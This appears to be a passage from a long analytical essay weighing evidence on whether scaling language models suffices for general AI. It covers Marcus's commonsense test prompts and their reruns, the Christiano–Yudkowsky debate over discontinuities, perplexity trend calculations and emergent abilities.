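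The dilemma is a fair criticism of the evidence people had in 2020, though BERT needed separate training for each task and GPT-3 did not. P-tuning, a method introduced in March 2021 that trains the prompt as a set of numbers, partly answered it. In a later addendum, nost acknowledged that P-tuning had made GPT models competitive with BERT models of similar size on SuperGLUE, a collection of language tests. Prompting had evidently not shown everything the GPT models could do. As of November 2021, though, nost knew of no such result for a model as large as GPT-3.

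The draft also argues against the idea of developmental stages. Researchers at OpenAI had asked models of different sizes for the first and second presidents of the United States. Small ones favoured George Washington for both, and only those with about 3 billion parameters got both right. Instead, nost gave the four sizes of GPT-2 a dated list of all the presidents and recorded the probabilities for the start of each name. Even when a small model's first choice was wrong, the right name was often among its ten most likely. A test that counts only the first choice can therefore make gradual improvement look like a stage. The loss penalises the worst predictions most heavily, so training spreads a network's capacity over everything it does badly, and each skill should improve a little at a time. The draft makes an exception for arithmetic. An addendum adds early results from BIG-Bench, a large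 collaborative set of tests, in which two of the four tasks shown improved suddenly at around 100 billion parameters.

After reading tens of thousands of samples, nost thinks a model isn't more intelligent just because it makes the same mistakes less often. In one sample, GPT-3 recites an encyclopedia entry on a Harry Potter film, invents a plot in which Dumbledore dies and later turns up alive in the hospital wing, and ends with a film review. On this view, larger models only write for longer before becoming incoherent in this way. That would also explain why people could hardly tell GPT-3's news articles from a journalist's. Most short news items are generic, so a reader may see several before finding one that doesn't make sense.

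Gwern measures the same change by how many samples he has to read to find one worth showing. For poems, he had to read 50 to 100 with GPT-2 and about five with GPT-3. nost replies that this ratio doesn't show what kind of mistakes the model makes. A student who gets half the questions wrong may have learned half the course, whereas a model may answer a question correctly and then get it wrong when the wording changes slightly.

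That is true, but it gives too little weight to how often a system fails. A system that contradicts itself once in a hundred pages can do work that is impossible for one that does so on every page, even if the contradictions are equally absurd. The draft predicted that larger models would be useful but banal, and not smart in any way that GPT-2 wasn't. Later models were much better at reasoning than that prediction suggested. But developers also gave them post-training, so their success doesn't show that the fourth step was right about scale alone. By the time the draft appeared, its author no longer fully endorsed every claim in it.

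### Rules and interpolation

*How I'm thinking about GPT-N*, a LessWrong essay from January 2022, raises another objection, that neural networks mostly interpolate, or fill in between their training examples. A network fitted to points on the curve y = x² will follow the curve closely between those points but depart from it beyond their range. Scientific discovery needs rules that hold outside the data, such as Galileo's finding that a pendulum's period depends on its length, not its weight. GPT-3 answered only 35% of multiple-choice questions in school-level physics correctly, compared with 25% for guessing, although the equations were probably in its training text.

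Addition is an obvious counterexample, and there are others. In experiments on grokking, small Transformers trained on simple arithmetic operations suddenly reached 100% accuracy, so they must have found something equivalent to the rule. According to the essay, this will be rare, because the network must be able to carry out the rule with its own operations and training must happen to find the right parameters.

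The argument's best evidence comes from Jacob Springer and Garrett Kenyon, who studied Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. They built a small convolutional network, a type used mainly for images, that could represent the rule exactly with the right parameters. After more than a million examples, training had not found parameters that let the network predict two steps ahead. Training succeeded when the network had many redundant copies of its parts, and the number of copies needed rose quickly with the number of steps.

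This result shows that a network may be able to represent a solution that training doesn't find, which is a real problem for anyone who argues that training will produce a low-loss model because one exists. But a larger network solved the problem, as Gwern would expect. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much compute is needed and how quickly the necessary network size grows with the difficulty of the rule, and nobody could work out that growth rate from three language models.

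### What counts as a breakthrough

GPT-3 also has limits that extra training can't remove. It runs the same 96 layers for every token, however hard the question is, so it can't do long division on large enough numbers in a single step. Its parameters stay fixed after training, and it keeps nothing from a conversation once the text leaves its context.

Such limits don't refute the claim that no breakthrough was needed, because some have simple remedies. A model that writes out its working gets another pass through all its layers with each token it adds. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern (2022) lists this kind of "inner monologue" among the techniques producing striking gains. He also expected models to be able to learn continually once developers kept training them during use. In a later note, he writes that research still supports this but nobody yet does it in practice.

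Writing out the working is probably compatible with orthonormal's claim, because it needs no change to the network and anyone can try it in an afternoon. A new training method that teaches a model to reason at length is harder to classify. The 2022 essay on GPT-N shows how loose the claim had already become. It reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, thought GPT-N plus "a few other things" could be dangerous to humanity. Connor Leahy, another AI researcher, had suggested that a large Transformer could act as the world model for an otherwise simple learning agent. If a forecaster can add a few things without specifying them, almost nothing that happens later could count against the forecast.

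Sceptics can be equally flexible about which flaws they consider fundamental. *How I'm thinking about GPT-N* itself treats false statements and inconsistent answers as problems that engineers would soon solve. *A Bear Case*, a sceptical LessWrong post of March 2025, warns against that kind of optimism. It claims that models' difficulty in recognising good ideas had looked easy to fix since GPT-3.5, or perhaps GPT-2, but had proved hard. That judgement was about the models of early 2025. A forecaster in 2020 had no reliable way to tell which problems would be easy to fix.

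Gwern's 2020 essay holds that even recurrent networks, the older design, would probably have worked, and that the Transformer's advantage is mostly efficiency. But if recurrent networks would have cost more than anyone could pay, efficiency was the breakthrough. In 2022 he was watching networks without attention, on the theory that differences between designs matter little at large scale. His later note says that these networks have remained distinctly inferior and that nobody uses them in practice. The argument from the GPT series is stronger if it claims only that nothing beyond the Transformer was needed, without addressing whether the Transformer itself was needed.

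### How far two successes should move an opinion

The inference from the GPT series to the scaling hypothesis can be written as a calculation with Bayes' rule. Suppose that, before GPT-2 and GPT-3, a forecaster gives a 20% probability to the hypothesis that scale suffices for general intelligence. The other 80% goes to the possibility that the gains stall somewhere short of it. If scale suffices, the gains that followed were likely, say 90%. If the gains stall somewhere, they could have stalled before GPT-3 or after it, so say 50%. These numbers are only illustrative. The new probability that scale suffices is

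(0.20 × 0.90) / (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.50) = 0.18 / 0.58 = 31%

The result depends heavily on the second likelihood:

| Probability of the observed gains if scale does not suffice | Resulting probability that scale suffices |
|---|---|
| 10% | 69% |
| 30% | 43% |
| 50% | 31% |
| 70% | 24% |
| 90% | 20% |

GPT-3 should therefore greatly raise the probability that scale suffices for someone who would otherwise have found its results astonishing, but barely raise it for someone who expected a good run before a stall. A rough estimate of the chance of those results if scale does not suffice depends on where a stall might come. GPT-3 took about two and a half orders of magnitude more compute than GPT-2. If a stall were equally likely anywhere in the first five orders of magnitude after GPT-2, the chance of reaching GPT-3 without one would be 50%. If it were equally likely anywhere in the first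 ten, the chance would be 75%, and the probability that scale suffices would rise only to 23%.

It helps to divide the 80% into two cases, because the GPT series bears on them very differently:

| Hypothesis | Before | Probability of the observed gains | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale suffices | 20% | 90% | 30% |
| Scale helps for now and stalls later | 50% | 80% | 67% |
| Scale has already stalled | 30% | 5% | 3% |

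The series nearly rules out the view that scale had already stalled. Some people held this view in 2020, and Gwern's suspicion about the bending curves came close to it. But the other two hypotheses both predicted that GPT-3 would be better than GPT-2, so its success barely distinguishes them. "Scale suffices" was 40% as likely as "helps for now" before the evidence and is 45% as likely afterwards. Its probability rises from 20% to 30% almost entirely because the stall hypothesis is nearly ruled out, and most of the probability that hypothesis loses goes to "helps for now".

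The second transition is weaker evidence than the first because, if scale helps for now, one success makes another more likely. Applying the original update twice, as if the transitions were independent, gives 45%, which is too high.

Selection bias weakens the evidence further. Developers enlarged many kinds of models in these years, and people discuss the GPT series because it worked. Suppose there were ten such lines of research, and each had a 30% chance of two impressive steps even if scaling would soon stall. The chance that at least one would succeed is then 97%, so a forecaster who learns only that at least one did should stay at about 20%. This discount is too large for the loss curve, which Kaplan and colleagues published before GPT-3. It applies better to the new abilities, which nobody had predicted in any detail.

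A longer run of successes would separate the two surviving hypotheses better. In the example where a stall must come within five orders of magnitude, the chance of getting through four without one would be 20%, and doing so would raise the probability that scale suffices to 53%. Gwern judged in 2022 that the curves still had not bent, but thought the next two years might disappoint. Because of the Chinchilla results, he also expected parameter counts to stop growing for a while.

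None of these percentages includes a date, and progress can be delayed for reasons unrelated to the hypothesis. Gwern's list of what could go wrong in 2022 included a shortage of investment and a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where many of the world's advanced chips are made. If that happened, he wrote, people could forget about forecasts of general AI by 2029.

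## Gary Marcus's test prompts and what larger models fixed

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and founder of Robust.AI, saw evidence against scale in the same models Gwern looked at. In *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, published in The Gradient in January 2020, he treated GPT-2 as a test of an old philosophical dispute. Nativists, from Plato and Kant to Noam Chomsky, hold that intelligence needs firm starting points, such as an innate grammar or innate concepts of space, time and objects. Empiricists, following John Locke, hold that nearly everything comes from experience. GPT-2 was a network trained on 40 gigabytes of text, with no built-in grammar or concepts, so Marcus took its failures as evidence against empiricism.

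Marcus typed the beginnings of sentences and let GPT-2 finish them. After "I put two trophies on a table, and then add another", it gave the total as "five trophies". For a prompt that put one cookie on each of four plates, it gave the total as "24, 5 as a topping and 2 as the filling". It correctly completed prompts about people who grow up in Athens, Rome and Shanghai with Greek, Italian and Mandarin, but of five smaller places it got only Figueres, in Spain, right. It wrote that someone from Hamburg spoke fluent English. Three completions about a man from Delphi gave his language as Greek, Latin and "Coptic Arabic".

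Marcus granted that GPT-2 wrote fluently and usually kept to the topic. He thought it failed because predicting a word is different from working out what has happened, which requires keeping track of objects and events. He concluded that, given how much data and money had already gone into such systems, the results were "a clear sign that it is time to consider investing in different approaches". A month later, *The Next Decade in AI* (Marcus, 2020) proposed a hybrid system that would reason with explicit knowledge and cognitive models (internal representations of what exists and how it behaves).

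GPT-3 did not change Marcus's mind. In *GPT-3, Bloviator* (2020), he and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, published six prompts that it failed. OpenAI had not given them access, so a colleague with access ran the tests. In one prompt, you absentmindedly pour a teaspoon of grape juice into your cranberry juice, can't smell it because of a cold, and drink it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, a dining table is too wide for the doorway, and GPT-3 suggested sawing the door in half. Told that someone had left clothes at the dry cleaner's and asked where the clothes were, GPT-3 replied, "I have a lot of clothes."

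Marcus and Davis thought GPT-3 had written about death because similar phrases often follow a story about drinking something you can't smell. It answered correctly when they recast the juice story as a multiple-choice question about dangerous mixtures. One could object, as nost did, that the first wording had tested the prompt and not the ability. Marcus and Davis replied that users can't know in advance which wording will work. That is a strong objection to relying on GPT-3 for advice, but a weaker one to the claim that the network contains the knowledge.

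### The full list of tests

The six failures came from a longer list, which the pair published as *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*. The list has about 80 prompts, most of them run at two settings, one of which adds randomness to the choice of words. Of the 157 runs, they scored 71 as successes, 70 as failures and 16 as flawed, and warned that these totals were "essentially meaningless". They had designed the prompts to be hard and tried them first on AI Dungeon, a text game that ran on a version of GPT-3. They dropped the prompts it handled well and didn't record how many there were.

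The list also shows that GPT-3 could already solve at least two of the six failed problems some of the time in 2020. With randomness switched off, it wrote about sawing the door in half, but at the other setting it said that the table would have to come apart, which Marcus and Davis scored as a success. They also scored a success on a prompt about stirring lemonade with a cigarette, where the run without randomness had the cigarette butt get stuck in the glass. The random run digressed about the Cremation Association of North America. The article printed the failed run in both cases.

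### The reruns

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, answered Marcus in June 2022 with *My Bet*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He gave OpenAI's latest version of GPT-3 nine of the prompts that GPT-2 had failed and all six from the GPT-3 article, with the wording unchanged. He also tried a similar problem for each prompt, in case OpenAI had added Marcus's examples by hand. He reported no sign that it had, though he didn't list the variants.

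The newer model counted three trophies and four cookies, and it said the clothes were at the dry cleaner's. It still said that someone from Trenton, New Jersey, spoke fluent Spanish, which Alexander thought was a fair guess because Americans seldom announce that they speak fluent English. When he asked about the person's first language instead, the model answered English. He saw a cycle in which a critic shows that a model fails at trivial tasks, a bigger model does them, and the critic finds slightly less trivial ones.

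Davis and Marcus (2022) responded in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* by rerunning their whole set. They pointed out that Alexander had retested only failures, so he could detect improvement but not deterioration. They found some of both. For example, when two of six frogs left a log and three joined, GPT-3 correctly answered seven in 2020, but the 2022 version answered five. The newer version's answers were much less bizarre, but strict grading showed only a slight gain.

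A forum post, *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs*, reported the next round soon after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023.

| Prompts | Original result | Model in the rerun | Result of the rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 that GPT-2 failed | 0 of 9 | Improved GPT-3, 2022 | 5 to 7 of 9, depending on strictness |
| 6 that GPT-3 failed | 0 of 6 | Improved GPT-3, 2022 | 4 of 6, plus half a point |
| The full set for GPT-3 | 71 of 157 runs (45%) | Improved GPT-3, 2022 | 40 of 80 (50%) |
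| The 15 in Alexander's post | 0 of 15 | GPT-4, 2023 | 15 of 15 |

The objection about selection is serious for the six GPT-3 prompts. If the old model had an independent 45% chance of passing each prompt, it would pass at least four of the six on a second try about a quarter of the time. This is only a rough comparison, because some prompts are harder than others, but it shows that a score of four or five out of six is weak evidence of improvement. The result for the full set is also imprecise. With samples of 157 and 80, the standard error of the five-point difference is about seven points, so the data are consistent with both no improvement and a gain of 15 points.

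Size may not explain the results in the second and third rows. The known difference between the newer GPT-3 and the 2020 model is that OpenAI had trained the newer one further to follow instructions, though Alexander called it bigger. Only the GPT-2 prompts involve a clear increase in parameters, more than a hundredfold, and the model that passed them also had the extra training.

### Fixed by scale or fixed by exposure

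In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, his June 2022 reply to Alexander, Marcus raised another possibility, that OpenAI had added the published examples to its training data. OpenAI kept that data secret, so outsiders couldn't rule this out. A model could be exposed to the examples through articles about the failures in a general collection of web pages, or through training examples the developer wrote to fix those failures.

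One commenter on the GPT-4 post strongly suspected that OpenAI had deliberately included Marcus's questions in GPT-4's training data. Another replied that the articles about them mostly reproduce GPT-3's wrong answers, so a model that merely copied would repeat the mistakes. That is a good point against crude copying, but Marcus and Davis had also explained the right answers, such as tipping the table on its side or taking off its legs. A third commenter reworded a couple of the prompts and found that GPT-4 did just as well. This makes simple memorisation less likely, but the sample is too small to settle the question.

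Outsiders couldn't check further because OpenAI hadn't disclosed GPT-4's size, architecture or training data. Marcus complained when the model was released that this left nobody able to explain its successes or predict its failures. For timelines, the lack of disclosure is a bigger obstacle than the contamination, because forecasters can't extrapolate from a model's size without knowing it.

A test that separates the explanations would need new problems of the same kinds, written after the models were trained and kept off the web. Each problem would be run many times on several models of known size, all trained on the same text and without post-training. The test would also include problems that the smaller models already solve, to check whether larger models do worse on them. If the larger models did better on the new problems, scale would explain the improvement. If they did better only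 on the published problems, the explanation would be exposure to those problems during training. If a model succeeded only after post-training, the improvement would be due to post-training.

None of the reruns meets these conditions, but the addition tests that Brown and colleagues ran on the eight sizes of GPT-3 came close. Hardly any of their random sums were in the training text, so having seen them before is unlikely to explain why larger models did better. These tests are much stronger evidence than a rerun of the trophy prompt against the complaint that these networks can't handle numbers. They don't show whether larger models improved on questions about juice, furniture or courtroom dress, where problems are harder to generate in bulk and people may disagree about the right answer.

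In *GPT-4 Can't Reason*, Arkoudas (2023) tested GPT-4 on 21 reasoning problems and concluded from its answers that it could not reason, despite a very substantial improvement over its predecessor. New problems like these can show that failures remain after the old ones have been fixed. Showing whether a larger model would remove them requires testing a range of sizes, and Arkoudas tested one model of undisclosed size.

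Later gains are even harder to attribute. *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, a LessWrong post of February 2025, credits much of the improvement on tasks like his to reasoning models, which can check their own work. These are still language models, but they have had a lot of extra reinforcement learning. Sceptics who said such systems would never do the tasks were wrong, but those who said size alone would not be enough may have been right.

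### The argument over a ceiling

Marcus mainly replied to Alexander that the issue was whether the general weaknesses would return, not the specific strings. He expected the weaknesses to return because he saw no sign that the models had acquired a model of the world. He offered to bet that, with unrestricted access to GPT-4, he and Davis would find many failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day, assuming GPT-4 was basically the same architecture with more data. Davis had just supplied an example. Told that Sally's cow had died yesterday and asked to reason step by step about when it would be alive again, GPT-3 answered nine months, the time it takes for a new cow to be born.

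Alexander declined the bet because he expected Marcus to win it. In Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling* (2022), he argued that finding failures in each new model was the wrong test, since Marcus had not identified any kind of reasoning problem that a GPT could never solve. He asked why, if GPT-2 could hypothetically solve 20% of the reasoning problems one might give a person and GPT-3 could solve 40%, some later version couldn't solve all of them.

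Accuracy could keep rising toward 100%, but the two scores don't show that it would. If each generation removed a quarter of the remaining failures, accuracy would go from 20% to 40%, 55%, 66% and 75%, and eventually approach 100%. If there were instead a ceiling at 70%, and each generation closed two fifths of the distance to it, accuracy would go from 20% to 40%, 52%, 59% and 64%. With 80 prompts, each measured score has a standard error of about five points, so nobody could tell the two curves apart at the next generation. The gap between them would reach two standard errors only at the third new generation. Marcus's list of failures and Alexander's list of repairs are both consistent with either curve.

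Alexander had a separate argument for doubting the ceiling. Marcus reasoned that a system that makes absurd mistakes has no model of the world. Alexander put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right against 63% for GPT-3, and nobody supposes that a five-year-old lacks some component that adults have. He thought people also start with rough pattern matching and gradually build something like logic out of it. The comparison rests on one child, and children and networks may err for different reasons, but it weakens Marcus's inference from ridiculous mistakes to a missing world model.

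He was less sure of the scaling hypothesis than his tone suggests. He gave a 66% chance that before 2030 a language model based on deep learning would make few or no embarrassing errors on practical reasoning. He gave a 90% chance that the first widely accepted general AI would descend from the kind of deep learning behind GPT-3, but only a 40% chance that this would happen without another paradigm shift, allowing for additions such as sensors and longer context. He also granted that someone could improve ELIZA, a keyword-matching chatbot from the 1960s, after every complaint without bringing it near human intelligence.

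Marcus's position has a different weakness. He allowed that with GPT-4 perhaps "it will take three paragraphs in a prompt rather than one to break it", and that absurd answers might become rarer. So unless he says how rare failures would have to be, models can improve for years without contradicting him. One commenter on the GPT-4 post defended this open-endedness, arguing that nobody has an exact account of what human flexibility consists of, so people can only keep looking for significant abilities that a model lacks. Another answered that if some class of problems really does stay hard, someone should be able to build a benchmark from it that models keep failing.

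### The bet on pictures

Alexander did bet a reader called Vitor, but about pictures rather than text. DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, muddled prompts that combined several objects, and Vitor thought that getting them right would require a model of the world. In June 2022 they bet $100 on five prompts. One asked for a library scene in stained glass, in which a raven holding a key perches on a woman's shoulder. For Alexander to win, the best system available by June 2025 had to get three of the five right in every detail, with ten attempts at each.

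Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025) records the scores. DALL-E 2 got none of the five prompts right. In September 2022 Alexander claimed victory with Google's Imagen, but professional evaluators credited it with only one, and in January 2024 they credited DALL-E 3 with two. On 1 June 2025 GPT-4o got all five on the first try, and Gwern, the agreed judge, ruled for Alexander. Vitor had bet money on a particular obstacle and a date, so the result counts against him in a way the reruns could not count against Marcus. It tells us less about scale, because these systems differed in much more than size.

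In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* (2025), Marcus conceded the bet but did not accept that image generators had mastered composition. He noted that the five prompts had been public for three years, long enough for developers to train on them. He asked GPT-4o for a line of figures that included a one-armed person, a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels, and it failed four times in a row. But it did draw a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top, from a prompt of Marcus's own. Exposure to Alexander's prompts can hardly explain that success. GPT-4o failed on a more crowded scene with several deliberate oddities, which suggests a limit on how much it could combine reliably.

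### What the sceptics hold now

In a 2025 comment on Astral Codex Ten, Marcus said his main claim in 2022 was that "pure scaling of training data would not solve hallucinations and reasoning". This is narrower than his verdict on GPT-2, because it would remain true if reinforcement learning on top of a language model solved both. He has not softened his position on general intelligence. *AGI has arrived* (Expansión, September 2026) reports that he disputes that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, is AGI.

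Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has moved closer to Marcus's view. In 2019, as Facebook's chief AI scientist, he dismissed Marcus's counting examples as a quirk of numbers, which nobody had specifically trained the network on. By 2023 Marcus was citing him for the view that GPT-4 was an "off-ramp" on the way to general AI. *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (Alliancy, September 2026) quotes him as calling large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. This claim is only about large language models, so someone could accept it and still expect human-level AI soon if they thought another design was close.

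In 2025, Marcus predicted that clear failures of composition would still be easy to find at the end of 2027 because of limitations inherent in language models. At the time, he found half a dozen in less than an hour, which provides a baseline for later searches.

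## The dispute over whether GPT-3 was a jump

Marcus and Alexander disagreed about what larger models would eventually be able to do. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who was at OpenAI when it built GPT-3, argued with Eliezer Yudkowsky about how suddenly AI would gain new abilities. They debated this in a written chat in September 2021 and continued in the comments after the transcript appeared online that November. GPT-3 was one of their main examples, and each thought it fitted his own view better.

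### What each of them expected

Christiano expects AI to become more useful along trends that people can measure. More concretely, he expected in a 2018 essay that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, compared with the 3 or 4% he cited as normal. He reasons that before anyone builds an extremely capable system, someone else will build a slightly worse one. Because developers compete to make useful products, the slightly worse one should already be worth a great deal.

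Yudkowsky agrees that every system has precursors but denies that a precursor with 95% of the technology has close to 95% of the effect. One of his examples is that chimpanzees have most of the human brain's machinery but have not built spacecraft. Another is a nuclear pile, whose behavior depends on the average number of new fissions each fission causes. After 10,000 generations, a reaction shrinks to less than a ten-thousandth of its size if that number is 0.999 but grows about 22,000-fold if it is 1.001. He expected world output to stay near its trend until some system crossed such a threshold, partly because regulation would keep weaker systems from changing the economy much.

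Yudkowsky said that GPT-3, like DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo and its protein-folding program AlphaFold 2, had surprised believers in smooth progress. He also said that many abilities seemed to emerge at the same time between GPT-2 and GPT-3. Christiano answered that GPT-3 was "much (much) closer" to what he expected than to what Yudkowsky did. He said that the models had improved steadily as they grew, that the step had cost about 100 times as much money, and that the result was "still really dumb". A cheap system that came from nowhere and was immediately worth billions would have counted against his view.

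Yudkowsky agreed that GPT-3 had few applications, but compared it to a self-driving car that handles 99% of road situations and is nearly worthless without the last 1%. Low revenue in 2021 was therefore compatible with both views. Many people's surprise at GPT-3 was also compatible with both, since Christiano could say that they had wrongly expected the scaling trend to break. Neither man pointed to a forecast of GPT-3 that he had published beforehand. Yudkowsky credited Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, with having done so, and said that being unsurprised afterwards was not enough.

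Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding anything to bet on. Christiano thought that Codex, OpenAI's new programming model, would soon earn under $10 million a year and then double its income annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years or made a massive leap within two. His view is hard to test because he mostly claims that trends may break and rarely predicts which one will or when.

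They did find one difference, over the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Yudkowsky put at least 16% on an AI being able to win a gold medal by the end of 2025, and Christiano settled on about 8%. In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced a score of 35 out of 42, enough for gold. That favours Yudkowsky's number by two to one. But DeepMind had reached silver a year earlier, so the record does not show a leap from nothing to gold. Christiano had also put 4% on an AI solving the hardest problem by then, and neither system solved it. The result is evidence that AI improved at mathematics faster than Christiano expected, but weaker evidence that the improvement was sudden.

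### Years of progress on the Penn Treebank

Judging whether GPT-3 was a jump requires a measure and a trend to compare it with. Matthew Barnett, who writes questions for the forecasting site Metaculus, said in the comments that he had plotted the best perplexity on the Penn Treebank over time. He thought GPT-3 was one or two years of ordinary progress ahead of the trend, which he called a discontinuity, but "not a very shocking one".

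Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts developed the usual way of measuring a jump, which is to calculate how many years the same improvement would have taken at the earlier rate. Her group looked for improvements equal to at least ten years of progress at that rate. The calculation works best on the loss, the logarithm of perplexity, because perplexity can't keep falling by a fixed number of points without reaching zero.

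Two results from before GPT-2 give a rough trend. In *Recurrent Neural Network Regularization* (2014), Wojciech Zaremba, Ilya Sutskever and Oriol Vinyals reported a perplexity of 78.4 for a single large LSTM. OpenCodePapers' *language modelling on penn treebank word*, a list of published scores, gives 46.34 for an LSTM-based model in a paper of August 2017. The loss therefore fell by ln(78.4/46.34), or 0.526, in about three years. That is 0.175 a year, or a fall in perplexity of about 16% a year.

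GPT-2 lowered the loss by a further ln(46.34/35.76), or 0.259, which is about a year and a half of progress at 0.175 per year. GPT-3 then lowered it by ln(35.76/20.5), or 0.556, which is a little over three years of progress at the same rate.

| | Date | Perplexity | Perplexity on the earlier trend | Progress since the row above, at the earlier rate | Time since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
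| Best LSTM-based model | August 2017 | 46.3 | 46.3 | 3 years | 3 years |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 35.8 | 36 | 1.5 years | 1.5 years |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 20.5 | 29 | 3.2 years | 1.3 years |

By this measure, GPT-2 arrived almost exactly on trend and GPT-3 about two years early, which agrees with Barnett's estimate. Neither comes near Grace's ten years. The two-year figure also depends on the scale. In raw perplexity points, GPT-3's improvement was worth only 1.4 years, and the model was barely early.

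The choice of baseline matters much more. OpenCodePapers also lists 46.54 for a model of September 2018, so the record had hardly moved in the year and a half before GPT-2. Researchers who kept to the older approach had reached only 44.9 by September 2019, which is a fall in loss of about 0.016 a year since 2017. At that rate, GPT-2's step was worth about 17 years and GPT-3's about 36, and both would count as discontinuities. (The list dates a score by its paper, and the 2017 score may come from a later revision. If so, the steps would be slightly longer on the first baseline and shorter on the second.)

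The LSTM models were trained on the Penn Treebank's own training portion, which has less than a million words, and most of those on the list had 22 to 26 million parameters. Many also kept adjusting to the test text as they processed it. GPT-2 was far larger, was trained on web pages, and was tested without any training on the Penn Treebank. The record improved sharply when OpenAI went beyond the old limits on data and model size. Someone extrapolating in 2018 from the recent LSTM results would have missed this improvement entirely, while someone using the longer trend would have predicted GPT-2's result well without knowing why. The longer trend's success is only mildly reassuring for forecasting, since two points and a lucky choice of starting year can make almost any trend look reliable.

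Progress in Go included a larger jump. Christiano estimated that Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other. DeepMind's AlphaZero stood about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, which amounts to 16 years of progress in roughly five. After some corrections, he put it about ten years ahead of the earlier trend. He attributed the jump to investment, because hardly anyone had spent much on Go before DeepMind did. He expected fewer such jumps in areas that already attract a lot of money, as language models increasingly did.

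### What perplexity leaves out

Gwern objected that perplexity was the wrong thing to plot because GPT-3 mattered for its new abilities, and nobody could tell from the curve when those would appear, as his essay on scaling had conceded. He argued that a forecaster could not tell from the losses alone that a model at 0.80 bits per character would be useful and one at 0.90 largely useless. He asked at what loss a model could break into computers, how large it must be to learn from examples in its prompt, and what a model with a trillion parameters would do that GPT-3 could not. A forecaster with only the perplexity curve could predict future losses but could not answer these questions.

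Gwern also thinks progress looks smooth because it consists of hundreds or thousands of S-shaped curves, whose sum looks straight. Each curve rises quickly when a model learns something and then levels off.

Average performance can rise smoothly even if each skill appears suddenly. Suppose that text prediction depends on 1,000 equally important skills, that a model acquires each one all at once, and that the amounts of compute they require are spread at random over ten orders of magnitude. Each tenfold increase in compute then adds about 100 skills, give or take 10, so average performance rises along a nearly straight line. For any particular skill, the line shows only that each tenfold increase has about a 10% chance of adding it.

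This is a strong argument against inferring that abilities improve smoothly because loss does. It does not show that abilities arrive suddenly, because 1,000 skills that each improved gradually would produce the same straight line. Barnett replied that when Google asked people whether a chatbot's answers made sense and were specific, the ratings improved almost linearly as perplexity fell. Christiano added that researchers extrapolate task scores as well as loss, and he offered to make predictions about benchmarks or revenue. Gwern had asked for such forecasts about the best models of November 2023, and Barnett admitted that he couldn't link to anyone who had made comparable ones before GPT-3.

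One commenter suggested that a smooth trend is useful for forecasting only if the chart also marks the levels of ability that matter. If a chart of Go programs' Elo ratings has a line at the level of professional players, readers can estimate roughly when programs will start to beat professionals, even though the programs' win rate will go from zero to high quite fast. The perplexity chart has no such lines, and nobody knew in advance what perplexity would make a model good enough to sell.

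Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI timelines, made a related point in a separate discussion. Another commenter had called GPT-3 an almost central example of continuous progress, because OpenAI had followed a predicted scaling law and the law had held. The commenter argued that any jump would have to come from a jump in spending. Kokotajlo replied that a jump on any "strategically significant" measure would count, and that GPT-3 might have been on trend in perplexity while breaking trends in reasoning, common sense or writing code. However, he thought it had not broken those trends and was a continuation of the trend set by earlier GPT models, including the trend in spending.

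The growth in model size mostly supports his view on spending. The best-known large models grew 50-fold in 16 months, from 340 million parameters in October 2018 (Google's BERT) to 17 billion in February 2020 (Microsoft's Turing-NLG). At that pace, another tenfold increase would take nine or ten months. GPT-3, which was about ten times larger than Turing-NLG, came after three and a half months, so it was about half a year early.

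Kokotajlo's standard is the right one for anyone worried about danger, because an AI that suddenly became good at breaking into computers would be just as dangerous even if its perplexity had been predictable. But the standard also makes jumps easy to find, because with dozens of measures, some will break their trend by chance, and people will remember those. For a fair test, people would have to choose the important measures before the model appears, which nobody did for GPT-3.

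### Abilities that appear only above some size

The following year, Wei, Tay and colleagues at Google and elsewhere gave the sudden gains a name. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On a graph, the score stays near chance over a range of sizes and then rises well above it. The examples included three-digit addition, using GPT-3's results, and WiC, the test of word meanings on which GPT-3 did no better than guessing. Someone who saw only the GPT-3 models might have concluded that scale would never help on WiC, but Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, scored above chance.

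Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from the scoring. Exact-match scoring gives no credit for an answer with even one wrong digit. If a model gets each digit right independently with probability p, it gets all n digits right with probability pⁿ.

| Accuracy per digit | Five-digit answer entirely right | Ten-digit answer entirely right |
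|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 8% | 0.6% |
| 0.7 | 17% | 3% |
| 0.8 | 33% | 11% |
| 0.9 | 59% | 35% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 90% |

When accuracy per digit rises by half, from 0.6 to 0.9, accuracy on five-digit answers rises more than sevenfold, from about 8% to 59%. On ten-digit answers it rises almost 60-fold, and a model with a per-digit accuracy of 0.6 might get none right on a 100-question test.

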